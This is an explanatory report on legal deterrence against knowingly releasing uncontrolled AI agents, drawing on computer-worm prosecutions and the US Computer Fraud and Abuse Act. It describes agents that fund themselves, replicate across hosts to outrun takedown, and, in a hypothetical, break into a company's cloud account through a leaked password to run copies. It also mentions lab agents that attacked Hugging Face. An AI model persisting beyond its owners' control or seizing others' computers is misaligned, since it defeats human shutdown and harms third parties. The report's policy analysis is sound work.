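# Legal deterrence and liability for knowingly releasing uncontrolled AI agents

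## What counts as knowingly releasing an uncontrolled AI agent, and how could law deter it?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal using software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. It may browse the web, write and run code, send messages, and spend money from an account or digital wallet. The person or company that started the agent usually supervises it and can end the program or cancel its accounts. An uncontrolled agent has no one supervising it and no one who can reliably stop it.

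An uncontrolled AI agent can arise by accident, but a person can also create one deliberately. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) and rent a server to run it on. Criminal law, civil liability for damage, and requirements that tie a running agent to its owner might discourage people from releasing agents this way. Here, "releaser" means the person who sets an agent running, whom statutes and bills often call its "operator" or "deployer", and "developer" means whoever built the underlying model or the agent software.

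The law can threaten only people and companies because, as *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) observes, AI agents lack legal personhood, so nobody can sue one or charge it with a crime. The paper also warns that a regulator may identify and punish the person who deployed an agent and still be unable to halt it. A court order to stop the agent is useless if the person who released it can no longer stop it. The law therefore has to rely mostly on deterrence, which means preventing an act through fear of its legal consequences rather than making the act impossible.

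### Accident, carelessness, knowing release and malice

Agents escape human control in several ways, which differ in whether a person knew the agent would be uncontrolled and whether that person wanted harm. The law has reason to treat these cases differently.

In an accident, the people running the agent intend to keep control of it but lose it. The laboratory incidents of 2026 were accidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, those agents did not copy their own parameters or try to obtain replacement computing power, which a system trying to survive a shutdown would have done.

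Careless everyday use is more like a shopkeeper giving an agent the business's payment card to reorder stock, then going away for two weeks without ever checking what it buys. The shopkeeper could cancel the card from a phone at any time but has not thought about it.

A person knowingly releases an uncontrolled AI agent when they start it running while aware that it will be uncontrolled, whether or not they intend harm. Their motive may be money, curiosity or a belief that machines ought to be free. If they also want to cause damage, as the maker of ChaosGPT claimed to in 2023, the release is malicious. The threat of punishment then has to deter someone who sees the damage as a benefit.

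Some cases will be hard to classify. Someone might start an agent under proper supervision, lose interest after a few months and delete the passwords without shutting it down. It seems right to treat the deletion as the release, since that is when the person knowingly leaves the agent without a controller. An owner who forgets about the agent but keeps the passwords is still only careless.

### Measuring how far an agent has left its owner's control

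"Uncontrolled" is a matter of degree, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a scale for it. Their self-sovereign agent is a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it runs on, and that plans, decides and acts online with no continuing human part in its operation. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a human overseeing them in real time.
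- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

Qu and colleagues then arrange agents in four levels, each adding to the properties of the one before.

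| Level | What the agent can do | What would still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Long tasks with software tools, on accounts, computing power and money that a human sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, and expects to earn at least what it costs to run | Someone shuts down the particular server or account it depends on |
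| 3. Replication-persistent | Sets up new copies of itself elsewhere and carries on from them | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single company or person has a sufficient means |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], is at least as large as its operating cost, C, or E[R] ≥ C. Operating cost includes model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Persistence at Level 3 becomes practical when new copies start faster than others take them down, or λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

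Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They cite, among other evidence, a benchmark of freelance projects on which the tested agents completed about 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. That figure is from October 2025, which is old for this field, so it is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. Xu (2026) favours financial independence for agents, but *The Agent Economy* describes a different obstacle, which is that today's agents rely for every action on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

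The levels describe an agent's abilities, so they don't settle whether the person who released it is guilty. A person who starts a Level 1 agent and destroys the only credentials has made it uncontrolled, though it will probably stop running when the prepaid server time runs out. The owner of a much more capable agent may keep it under firm control. Hu and Rong similarly distinguish autonomy, which is running without continuous human direction, from sovereignty, which is the absence of anyone who can unilaterally end the system. A sophisticated agent on an ordinary cloud service has a lot of autonomy but little sovereignty, because the cloud company can switch it off. A simple program with rigid rules can be the reverse.

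### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

People controlled much of two projects from 2024 that are often cited as early examples of agents that run themselves.

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey allowed to post on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, a one-time grant according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*. Cryptocurrency traders then created a token, GOAT, in response to its posts, and the bot's allotted share rose to more than a million dollars in value. Although the story spread as that of an AI millionaire, Ayrey explains in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the bot's "human operator", that he selects among the branches of text the model produces. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes a post in which he wrote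 that he also managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. X could have suspended the account.

Outsiders could not check how independent the bot was. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, by the AI company Nous Research, complains that a developer with access to such an account can post or delete under the bot's name undetected. It likens this to watching a tightrope walker who wears safety ropes. For an audience that shares this view, giving up control is part of what makes the project worth doing.

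Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a computing platform, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000 could produce offspring with altered settings, and one that failed to do so in time would delete itself. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project for four months. They counted five generations, and by May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

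The developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect the agents' offspring after automated traders began buying up the new tokens at launch, leaving the offspring short of funds. Phala nonetheless advertises the agents as evolving "without human intervention". X also kept some control over the agents through posting limits, phone verification and the power to suspend accounts.

It is less clear whether the developers could also have terminated an agent, because Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts. In the 2025 study they mention a developers' "kill switch" that could terminate any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents* they write that even the original developers could not terminate an agent after deployment. The earlier account deserves more weight because it rests on months of observation and two interviews with core developers, while the later paper uses Spore.fun as a short illustration.

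Some of the confusion comes from the term "self-sovereignty", which *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) ties to an agent's ownership of its wallet keys and control of its digital accounts. An agent can meet that description and still depend on a platform, host or developer that can shut it down. Neither Truth Terminal nor Spore.fun was clearly an uncontrolled agent. Truth Terminal is close to Level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale. Spore.fun had the self-funding of Level 2 and the copying of Level 3, but all the copies ran on Phala's network.

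### Criminal law, civil law and the releaser's state of mind

One release can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the punishment may include prison. In a civil case, the injured party sues and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The usual remedy is compensation, though a court can also order the defendant to do or stop doing something. Insurance may cover a civil judgment but not a prison sentence.

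Most serious crimes have a mental element, a state of mind that the prosecution must prove along with the act. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, ranks four such states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below them and requires no proof of a state of mind. In each of the following examples, a neighbour's shed burns down.

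- Purpose: a man sets fire to the shed because he wants it gone.
- Knowledge: he burns his own shed for the insurance money. The neighbour's shed shares a wall with it, and although he bears the neighbour no ill will, he is practically certain that both will go.
- Recklessness: he lights a bonfire on a dry, windy day, sees the sparks drifting towards the shed and carries on. He has consciously taken a substantial and unjustified risk.
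- Negligence: he tips barbecue ashes into a bin beside the fence, and it never crosses his mind that they are still hot. A careful person would have checked.
- Strict liability: a contractor blasting rock on the next plot takes every sensible precaution, and a spark reaches the shed anyway. In most US states the contractor must pay without proof of fault.

Punishment generally gets heavier towards the top of this ladder. Civil claims for damage usually require negligence. Strict liability is also mostly civil, except for minor offences such as some traffic violations.

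The word "knowing" in "knowing release" refers only to the loss of control. The releaser may have any state of mind about the harm that follows: they may hope for it, see the risk and accept it, or sincerely but foolishly believe that the agent is harmless. A law against releasing uncontrolled agents could therefore require knowledge only of the loss of control, whereas a law against damaging computers would require proof about the damage. Deliberate ignorance is a weak defence under either law, because American courts commonly treat someone who takes steps to avoid learning an obvious fact as knowing it.

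### A test case

A person with $200,000 in assets runs an open-weight model as an agent on rented servers, tells it to earn money and keep running, and then gives up the means to stop it. The person does not tell the agent to break any law but knows that it might.

The agent starts at Level 1, spending its releaser's money, and rises to Level 2 if it covers its own costs. At Level 2, the company that rents out the servers could still switch it off. That company is a gatekeeper, a business whose service the agent needs, but it may not know what its customer has left running. If the agent sets up copies with other hosts, even a company that notices it can remove only the copies on its own servers.

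This releaser knows, in the full legal sense, that the agent is out of control. But knowing that the agent might commit a crime falls short of the practical certainty that the law requires for knowledge of a result. It fits recklessness instead, if the risk was substantial and unjustified.

### How the threat of punishment is supposed to work

The simplest model of deterrence treats the would-be offender as someone doing a sum. The economist Gary Becker gave it mathematical form in 1968. Let p be the chance of punishment, S its severity expressed in money, and B the benefit the person expects from the act. The person refrains when

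p × S > B.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the releaser in the test case expects to gain $15,000 and sees a 5% chance of losing the whole $200,000. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000, which is less than the gain, so the person releases the agent. If the perceived chance rises to 10%, the expected penalty becomes $20,000, which is more than the gain, so the person refrains.

Criminologists call the chance of punishment "certainty". It is the product of the chances that someone notices the agent, traces it to a person, brings a case and wins. Severity covers fines, damages, prison and a ruined career. In the formula, doubling certainty or severity has the same effect, though real people may not respond that way.

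Speed matters because people give less weight to penalties that come later. If the person in the example discounts money at 10 per cent a year and the penalty arrives four years after the release, that $20,000 is worth $20,000 ÷ 1.1⁴, or about $13,700, at the time of release. This is less than the $15,000 gain, so the penalty no longer deters the release.

All of these quantities are the releaser's own estimates. A severe law does not deter people who have never heard of it, and someone who wrongly believes that rented servers are untraceable will act as though p were close to zero. The benefit can also include things other than money, such as the satisfaction of the experiment or the audience that Nous Research had in mind, which a prosecutor cannot reduce. The law also has to deter the person before the release. Someone who has given up the means to stop the agent cannot call it back in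 response to a later threat, although fear of punishment might still persuade that person to warn the hosting company.

Qu and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment will deter many people. They argue that those who act from ideology, curiosity or malice may not care about legal risk, especially when deployment is cheap, and that regulation may reduce releases by law-abiding people but not anonymous ones. They cite Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, but these examples prove little about deterrence, because Qu and colleagues identify no law that either project broke and no threat of punishment that its makers ignored. Both teams also worked under their own names rather than anonymously.

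## What happened to the people who released computer worms?

Courts have seen few cases about the release of AI agents, but they have been sentencing people for releasing computer worms since 1990. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines without further instruction from whoever started it. A virus also spreads, but it attaches itself to other files or software, and people often use the two words interchangeably. Worms follow fixed rules and cannot plan as an AI agent does, but many of the people who released them, like the releaser in the test case, started something they could not stop.

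### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was by exploiting flaws he had found. He wrote a worm meant to spread widely across the Internet, then a group of university, government and military networks, while using little computer time and attracting no attention.

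The worm could break into a computer in four ways. Two relied on programming errors, one in a mail program and one in a program that gives out limited information about a computer's users. The third exploited the "trusted hosts" feature, which lets a person with privileges on one computer use the same privileges on another. The fourth was to guess passwords by trying many in rapid succession.

Morris did not want the computers to crash. Several copies of the worm on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he made the worm check for an existing copy before installing itself. A programmer could block the worm by making a clean computer report that it already had a copy, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He also relied on people shutting their computers down every week or two, which would remove any copies that had built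 up.

This design worked only if repeat attempts on the same computer were rare. After the first infection, about one in seven further attempts added another copy. Seven attempts between shutdowns would add one copy, which is harmless, but 700 would add about 100. Morris had greatly underestimated the number of attempts, which also grew because each new copy tried to enter other computers.

Robert Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. He soon discovered that it was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected, and computers around the country crashed or froze. He and a friend at Harvard then sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm at each site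 ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

Morris comes close to this report's definition of a knowing releaser. He made the worm hard to detect and kill, and once it was running he could only ask other people to stop it. The one-in-seven rule, which he added to make the worm harder to get rid of, also overloaded the computers.

He stayed anonymous for only a few days. Another friend called *The New York Times* to explain that the outbreak was an accident and let slip the worm author's initials, which the reporter John Markoff used to identify him.

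### What the government had to prove against Morris

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) then applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. Federal interest computers included those used only by the US government. The judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, fined him $10,050, and made him pay for his own supervision.

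On appeal, Morris argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. On that reading, the government would have had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers, which would have been difficult because he had tried to avoid it. The government replied that the comma after "authorization" separated the two parts of the sentence.

The Second Circuit did not think it could decide the question from a comma, so it looked at how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced both with a single "intentionally" before the access. A Senate committee had explained that the stricter word would protect people who got into someone else's files by mistake, which is a concern about access rather than damage.

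Morris replied, plausibly, that other parts of the CFAA state a mental element twice only because each half of the offence requires a different one, and that a single mention is enough when the same element covers both. But the 1984 version had stated the same mental element twice, which counted against this explanation. Some passages in the committee reports favoured Morris, including one that called the new offence "malicious damage", but the judges dismissed them as isolated language.

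The government therefore had to prove that Morris intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to cause damage.

Morris also argued that he had authorised access to some computers on the network, through his accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and had at most exceeded that access. The court rejected this too, because he had not used the mail or user-information programs for anything like their intended function, and the worm had guessed passwords to computers on which he had no account.

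Prosecutors could easily prove that Morris intended to break in, because he had written each method himself. Intent would be harder to prove against someone who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the methods. Congress has rewritten the provision since the 1991 ruling, so that ruling does not determine what prosecutors must prove today.

### Six later cases

| Author and program | Motive | How the author was found | Charge | Sentence |
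|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Smith, Melissa (1999) | Unclear; he said he expected only minor damage | Tip from America Online | Knowingly spreading a virus with intent to cause damage; computer-related theft under state law | 20 months in prison, $5,000 federal fine, 100 hours of community service |
| Onel de Guzman, ILOVEYOU (2000) | Passwords for free internet access | Internet providers traced the virus to his telephone line | Misuse of "access devices", and theft; prosecutors dropped the case | None |
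| Jan de Wit, Anna Kournikova (2001) | To see whether people had learned from earlier outbreaks | Confessed online and went to the police | Spreading data in a computer network with intent to cause damage | 150 hours of community service |
| Jeffrey Parson, Blaster.B (2003) | Unclear; the worm attacked a Microsoft website | The worm contacted a website registered in his name | Intentionally causing and attempting to cause damage to a protected computer | 18 months in prison, 100 hours of community service |
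| Sven Jaschan, Sasser (2004) | Began by writing a worm to remove rival worms | Acquaintances wanted Microsoft's reward | Computer sabotage and altering data | 21 months, suspended, and 30 hours of community service |
| Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, Mirai (2016) | Money and an advantage over business rivals | FBI investigation; a journalist separately named Jha and White | Conspiracy to violate the CFAA | Five years of probation, 2,500 hours of community service, $127,000 in restitution |

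Unlike the others, Mirai stayed under its creators' control. It was a botnet, a group of hijacked devices controlled together, and it spread through poorly secured cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its creators used it to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. PBS reports that they built it to knock rival servers for the computer game Minecraft offline, hoping to win over the players or sell the servers' owners protection against such attacks.

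### Tips, boasts and confessions

Investigators rarely had only the program's code to work from. Smith, for example, posted the infected document through a stolen America Online account and his own account with a local internet provider. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002), an America Online representative tipped off the New Jersey authorities, and police arrested him on 1 April 1999, six days after the virus appeared.

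Parson made his worm easy to trace to him. He had taken the existing Blaster worm and added a way to get back into infected computers, each of which reported to the site t33kid.com. He had registered the site in his own name and given his home address, according to CRN's *FBI Nabs Teen Suspect In MSBlaster Variant Worm*. Agents also traced the site to an internet provider in California and then to a customer who had chatted with Parson online, according to eWeek. They searched Parson's home a week after the release. He admitted to the FBI that he had altered Blaster and used the result to infect other people's computers, according to the criminal complaint as reported in InfoSec News's *Federal criminal complaint against Jeffrey Lee Parson* (2003).

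Jha took more care to hide his name, but he drew attention to himself. As "Anna-Senpai" he taunted rival hackers on a forum and, when he applied to join a group there, listed the programming languages he knew. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that the list closely matched the one on Jha's LinkedIn page (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017). Krebs then found an old username of Jha's on an anime fan site, where the user's watch list included *Mirai Nikki*, the source of the botnet's name. Identifying Jha took months and hundreds of hours of work. Krebs had a personal reason to persist, since Mirai had forced his site offline for nearly four days.

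In November 2003 Microsoft set up a $5 million fund to reward people whose information led to the arrest and conviction of those who released major worms and viruses. Such a reward works only if somebody else knows who the author is, and some of Jaschan's acquaintances knew that he had written the Sasser worm. Sasser appeared at the end of April 2004. Within about a week, they had asked Microsoft whether they could expect a reward for informing on him, and the police had arrested Jaschan, an 18-year-old in a village in northern Germany. Two informants shared $250,000 after his conviction.

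De Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman who had made his virus with a ready-made toolkit, gave himself up within days. By then Smith, who was cooperating with the FBI while he awaited sentence, had given the bureau de Wit's name and address, according to court papers that became public in 2003.

Everyone convicted in these later cases admitted what they had done. This made the prosecutions much simpler, because the state did not have to prove at a contested trial who had released the worm or what that person had intended.

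### Why most of the sentences were light

Smith's lawyer had hoped to avoid prison, but the judge said a prison term was needed to deter others, according to The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months*. Smith received 20 months, while the federal sentencing guidelines called for 46 to 57. The U.S. Department of Justice had recommended the reduction because Smith had helped with other investigations. A state court then imposed a ten-year term and a $2,500 fine, but a plea deal let the state term end with the federal one, according to CBS News' *'Melissa' Creator Gets 2nd Jail Term*.

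Parson's charge carried up to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minneapolis, Minnesota 18 year old Arrested for Developing and Releasing B Variant* (2003). His plea bargain suggested 18 to 37 months, and Virus Bulletin's *Minimum sentence for Blaster author* (2005) notes that prosecutors asked for 37. The judge sentenced him to 18. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005) gives her reasons: he had turned 18 only three weeks before the release, he had a history of mental illness, and his parents had not supervised his computer use. A German court sentenced Jaschan as a juvenile because he was 17 when he wrote Sasser.

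The Mirai authors avoided prison by working for the government. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*, prosecutors credit them with contributing to other complex investigations, and their sentences require them to keep helping. One of them, Jha, received a heavier penalty for separate attacks on Rutgers University, where he was a student. According to the department's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m*, he was ordered to pay $8.6 million in restitution, a sum few 22-year-olds could pay, and to serve six months of home incarceration.

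A conviction did not necessarily ruin a career. Morris became a tenured professor at MIT, where he had released his worm, and a partner in the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*. A German security company hired Jaschan before his trial. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that Jha had found part-time work at a cybersecurity firm by the time of his sentencing, and that prosecutors cited his progress in arguing against prison.

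There were good reasons for these outcomes, since several offenders were very young and cooperation helped the police catch other people. But a would-be worm author who looked up the cases would learn that a young first offender who confesses and helps the FBI may well stay out of prison. In the formula from the previous section, S is smaller than one would expect from the maximum penalties.

The Mirai case also shows that the threat of prosecution can make matters worse. FBI agents questioned White and Jha soon after Mirai appeared in August 2016. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), Mirai's creators then tried to distance themselves from it by publishing its source code, and dozens of copycat botnets soon followed. Only three people had controlled Mirai until then, but publishing the code let anyone run a version of it, and its creators could not stop them.

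The questioning did not persuade them to give up crime either. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, Jha and Norman infected more than 100,000 further devices between December 2016 and February 2017 and used them mainly for advertising fraud. The Mirai charge to which all three pleaded guilty was for operating the botnet. Publishing the code, the act that most resembled an uncontrolled release, was not charged separately.

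### Authors who underestimated the spread

When Smith pleaded guilty, he told the court he had expected any financial harm to be minor, and at his sentencing he called the release a "colossal mistake", according to The Daily Utah Chronicle (2002). Melissa sent itself to the first 50 addresses in a victim's address book. If every recipient had opened the attachment and had 50 new contacts, one infection would have led to 50 more, then 2,500, then 125,000. The real numbers were lower because most people do not open every attachment and many contacts overlap, but the virus could still spread widely before its author had time to reconsider.

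Smith accepted in his plea agreement that Melissa had caused more than $80 million in damage. The Irish Times gives an estimate of $1.2 billion, fifteen times as much. This gap is a reason for caution about press estimates of damage from worms, including the $10 billion often cited for ILOVEYOU.

Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet* cites a *Wired* article in which prosecutors said that Mirai's creators had not meant to bring down the internet either. Accused people have an obvious reason to claim that they didn't expect the damage. Morris's claim is the most believable because he had built a safeguard against overloading computers, though a bad one. Smith's is harder to accept in full because he pleaded guilty to intending damage, though he may have intended much less than he caused.

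This matters for deterrence because people weigh the punishment for what they expect to happen. A heavier penalty for large-scale damage will do little to discourage someone who expects a worm to cause only a little mischief. A penalty for the release itself might discourage them, because it would apply regardless of how much damage they expected.

### Why nobody could try Onel de Guzman

The ILOVEYOU virus spread around the world by e-mail on 4 May 2000. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, internet providers traced it to a telephone line in the Manila apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former computer student. His college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that would steal internet passwords and that shared features with the virus. Investigators had a suspect almost at once, but the Philippines had no law against computer crime.

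Investigators turned to a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards, account numbers and passwords, which carried a penalty of up to 20 years. Later that month, a senior justice official ruled that the law did not apply to computer crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*. The official wrote in a memorandum, which Pinsent Masons quotes, that no part of the law dealt with hacking. Investigators still filed charges in June, according to Ryu (2000), in *Philippines / Love Bug Indictment*.

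In August prosecutors dismissed all charges against the Love Bug suspect because the charges either did not apply to hacking or lacked sufficient evidence, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. According to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*, the National Bureau of Investigation asked for the case to be reopened, arguing that prosecutors had overlooked the use of the virus to break into computer systems, but no trial followed. The United States could not try him either, because its extradition treaty with the Philippines covers only acts that are crimes in both countries.

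At the time, de Guzman said only that he might have released the virus by accident. Twenty years later he told the journalist Geoff White that he had written it to steal passwords because he could not afford internet access, and that he had not expected it to reach America and Europe.

The Philippine Congress had been considering an electronic commerce bill for four years and passed it about a month after the outbreak, according to Cutler (2000). President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act on 14 June 2000, making it a crime to hack or to introduce viruses. The Act sets a prison term of six months to three years and a minimum fine, which E-Commerce Times' *‘Love Bug’ Suspect To Be Charged* gives as $2,350. The Act could not apply to de Guzman, because the Philippine constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law that did not exist when they acted. The country passed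 a broader Cybercrime Prevention Act in 2012.

In May 2000, investigators in the Philippines found a suspect within days, but this made no difference because the state had practically no chance of bringing a case. A country with no law that covers releasing an AI agent would have the same problem, and so would other countries that wanted to extradite the releaser.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The people accused of writing the two most notorious worms of 2017 worked for governments. WannaCry, which spread that May, locked people's files and demanded payment to release them. In 2018 the United States made public a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, whom it described as a North Korean government programmer, and in 2021 it announced an indictment of Park and two other North Koreans.

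NotPetya followed in June 2017. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies worldwide, including some in Russia. In October 2020 the United States announced an indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers and accused four of them of writing parts of the worm. The State Department later offered up to $10 million for information about the six.

None of these nine people is publicly known to have been arrested, and no court has heard the evidence against them, so the charges remain unproven. A government that sponsors an attack is unlikely to hand over the people who carried it out, so an indictment mainly limits where they can travel. The charges do not seem to have stopped the North Korean group. The 2021 indictment alleges that its members stole $11.8 million in cryptocurrency from a New York company in August 2020, nearly two years after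 the complaint against Park became public.

### The authors nobody found

The table contains only people whom investigators identified, so it makes worm authors look easier to catch than they are. Parson altered the Blaster worm, which someone else had written. The original author was still free when police arrested Parson, as Pinsent Masons noted at the time, and nobody has publicly identified that person since. Microsoft offered $250,000 each for the people behind Blaster, Sobig, MyDoom and, in 2009, Conficker. The Sasser reward is the only one it is known to have paid under the programme.

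The missing authors probably differ from those in the table. People who boast, use their own internet accounts or tell their friends are more likely to be caught, so they are over-represented among the known cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people release worms, half of them careless and half careful, and that investigators identify 80 per cent of the careless authors and 10 per cent of the careful ones. They find 40 careless authors and 5 careful ones, so careless people make up 89 per cent of the known authors but only half of the total. The overall chance of being identified is 45 per cent, but a careful person deciding whether to release a worm faces a chance of only 10 per cent.

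## Does existing computer-crime law cover a person who releases an agent?

American computer-crime law covers someone who sends an AI agent to break into a computer, but it probably does not cover the releaser in the test case, who tells an agent to earn money and keep running and knows only that the agent might break the law. Under the main provisions of the CFAA, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to enter someone else's computer or to damage one, and this releaser intends neither.

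### What prosecutors must prove

Robert Morris lost his appeal because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. Congress has since split the provision he violated into three offences, now in 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5).

| Offence | What the person does | State of mind about entering | State of mind about damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
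|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Intentional damage | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program or command that damages a protected computer | No entry needed | Intention | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 year |
| (B) Reckless damage | Enters a protected computer without authorisation and damages it | Intention | Recklessness | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 year |
| (C) Damage and loss | Enters a protected computer without authorisation, causing damage and financial loss | Intention | None | 1 year |

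Almost every computer on the internet is a protected computer, because the definition includes any machine that affects interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, such as deleting a file or slowing a website until nobody can use it. The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. Someone who commits the intentional-damage offence and knowingly or recklessly causes a death can go to prison for life.

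Morris would probably be guilty of reckless damage today, because his safeguard against overloading computers suggests that he knew the risk. Prosecutors would find intentional damage harder to prove, because the same safeguard shows that he tried to prevent it.

An agent that copies a customer list without altering it may cause no damage as the statute defines it. Section 1030(a)(2) covers that case by making it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. The maximum sentence is one year, or five if the offender acted for financial gain.

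### An agent that picks its own target

Suppose the agent in the test case runs short of money for its server. It finds a password that a small company's employee left in public code, logs in to the company's cloud account and starts several copies of itself there. The company's website stops responding, and removing the copies costs $30,000.

Much of the case is easy to prove. The company's machines are protected computers, nobody authorised the agent to use them, the website's failure is damage, and the cost is well over $5,000. The releaser's state of mind is harder to prove.

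For the intentional-damage offence, prosecutors can show that the releaser knowingly transmitted a program by loading the agent onto a rented server. But the releaser had permission to use that server and did not want to damage anyone's computer. For the reckless-damage offence, prosecutors can argue that the releaser consciously took an unjustified risk, but they would still have to prove that the releaser intentionally entered the company's computers, and the releaser had never heard of the company. The damage-and-loss offence also requires intentional entry, though it requires no state of mind about the damage.

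The company could sue instead, since the CFAA allows victims to claim compensation. It would face a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor, but would still have to show a violation of the same section, including intent. Negligence suits do not depend on the CFAA.

This weakens deterrence even when investigators are good at tracing agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have a 40 per cent chance of identifying whoever started an agent. If prosecutors then have a 90 per cent chance of convicting a person who ordered a break-in, that person's overall chance of being convicted is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. If they have only a 10 per cent chance of convicting the releaser in the test case, the releaser's overall chance is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. For a penalty of $200,000, the releaser's expected penalty is then $8,000, less than the $15,000 gain.

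### A hacker, a releaser and a publisher

The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts cases by how closely the user's instructions match what the agent did. The easiest case is a user who tells an agent to break into a named company. The instruction shows the user's intention, and using an agent is little different from using ordinary hacking software. The user could be guilty of intentional damage, reckless damage or theft of information, depending on what the agent was told to do once it had broken in.

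The test case is closer to Alston & Bird's example of a user who gives a capable agent a broad or vague goal. The firm expects courts in that situation to ask whether the break-in was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the instructions. That reading would favor prosecutors, because foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and Congress wrote "intentionally". Still, jurors have to infer intention from the circumstances, and some circumstances would count heavily against a person who released an agent. For example, a defendant who gave the agent password-cracking tools and a list of banks would have trouble convincing jurors that it was only meant to earn money.

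The firm considers criminal intent hardest to prove when an agent does something neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated. The releaser in the test case knew from the start that the agent might commit a crime, so they cannot claim that the crime was completely unforeseeable.

Someone who writes agent software and puts it online without running it is even less directly involved in a break-in. If a stranger downloads the software and orders an attack, the stranger commits the offence. Prosecutors would have to show that the publisher helped on purpose.

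### Amazon v. Perplexity

One way to close the gap is to treat the agent as a tool, so that its acts count as those of the person using it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this question on 4 August 2026 in a civil case about shopping.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose agent, "Assistant", can carry out tasks such as finding a product on Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise such products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the agent's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it, and Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar Californian law.

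In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off the site while the case continued. The judge thought Amazon's refusal mattered more than its customers' permission, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

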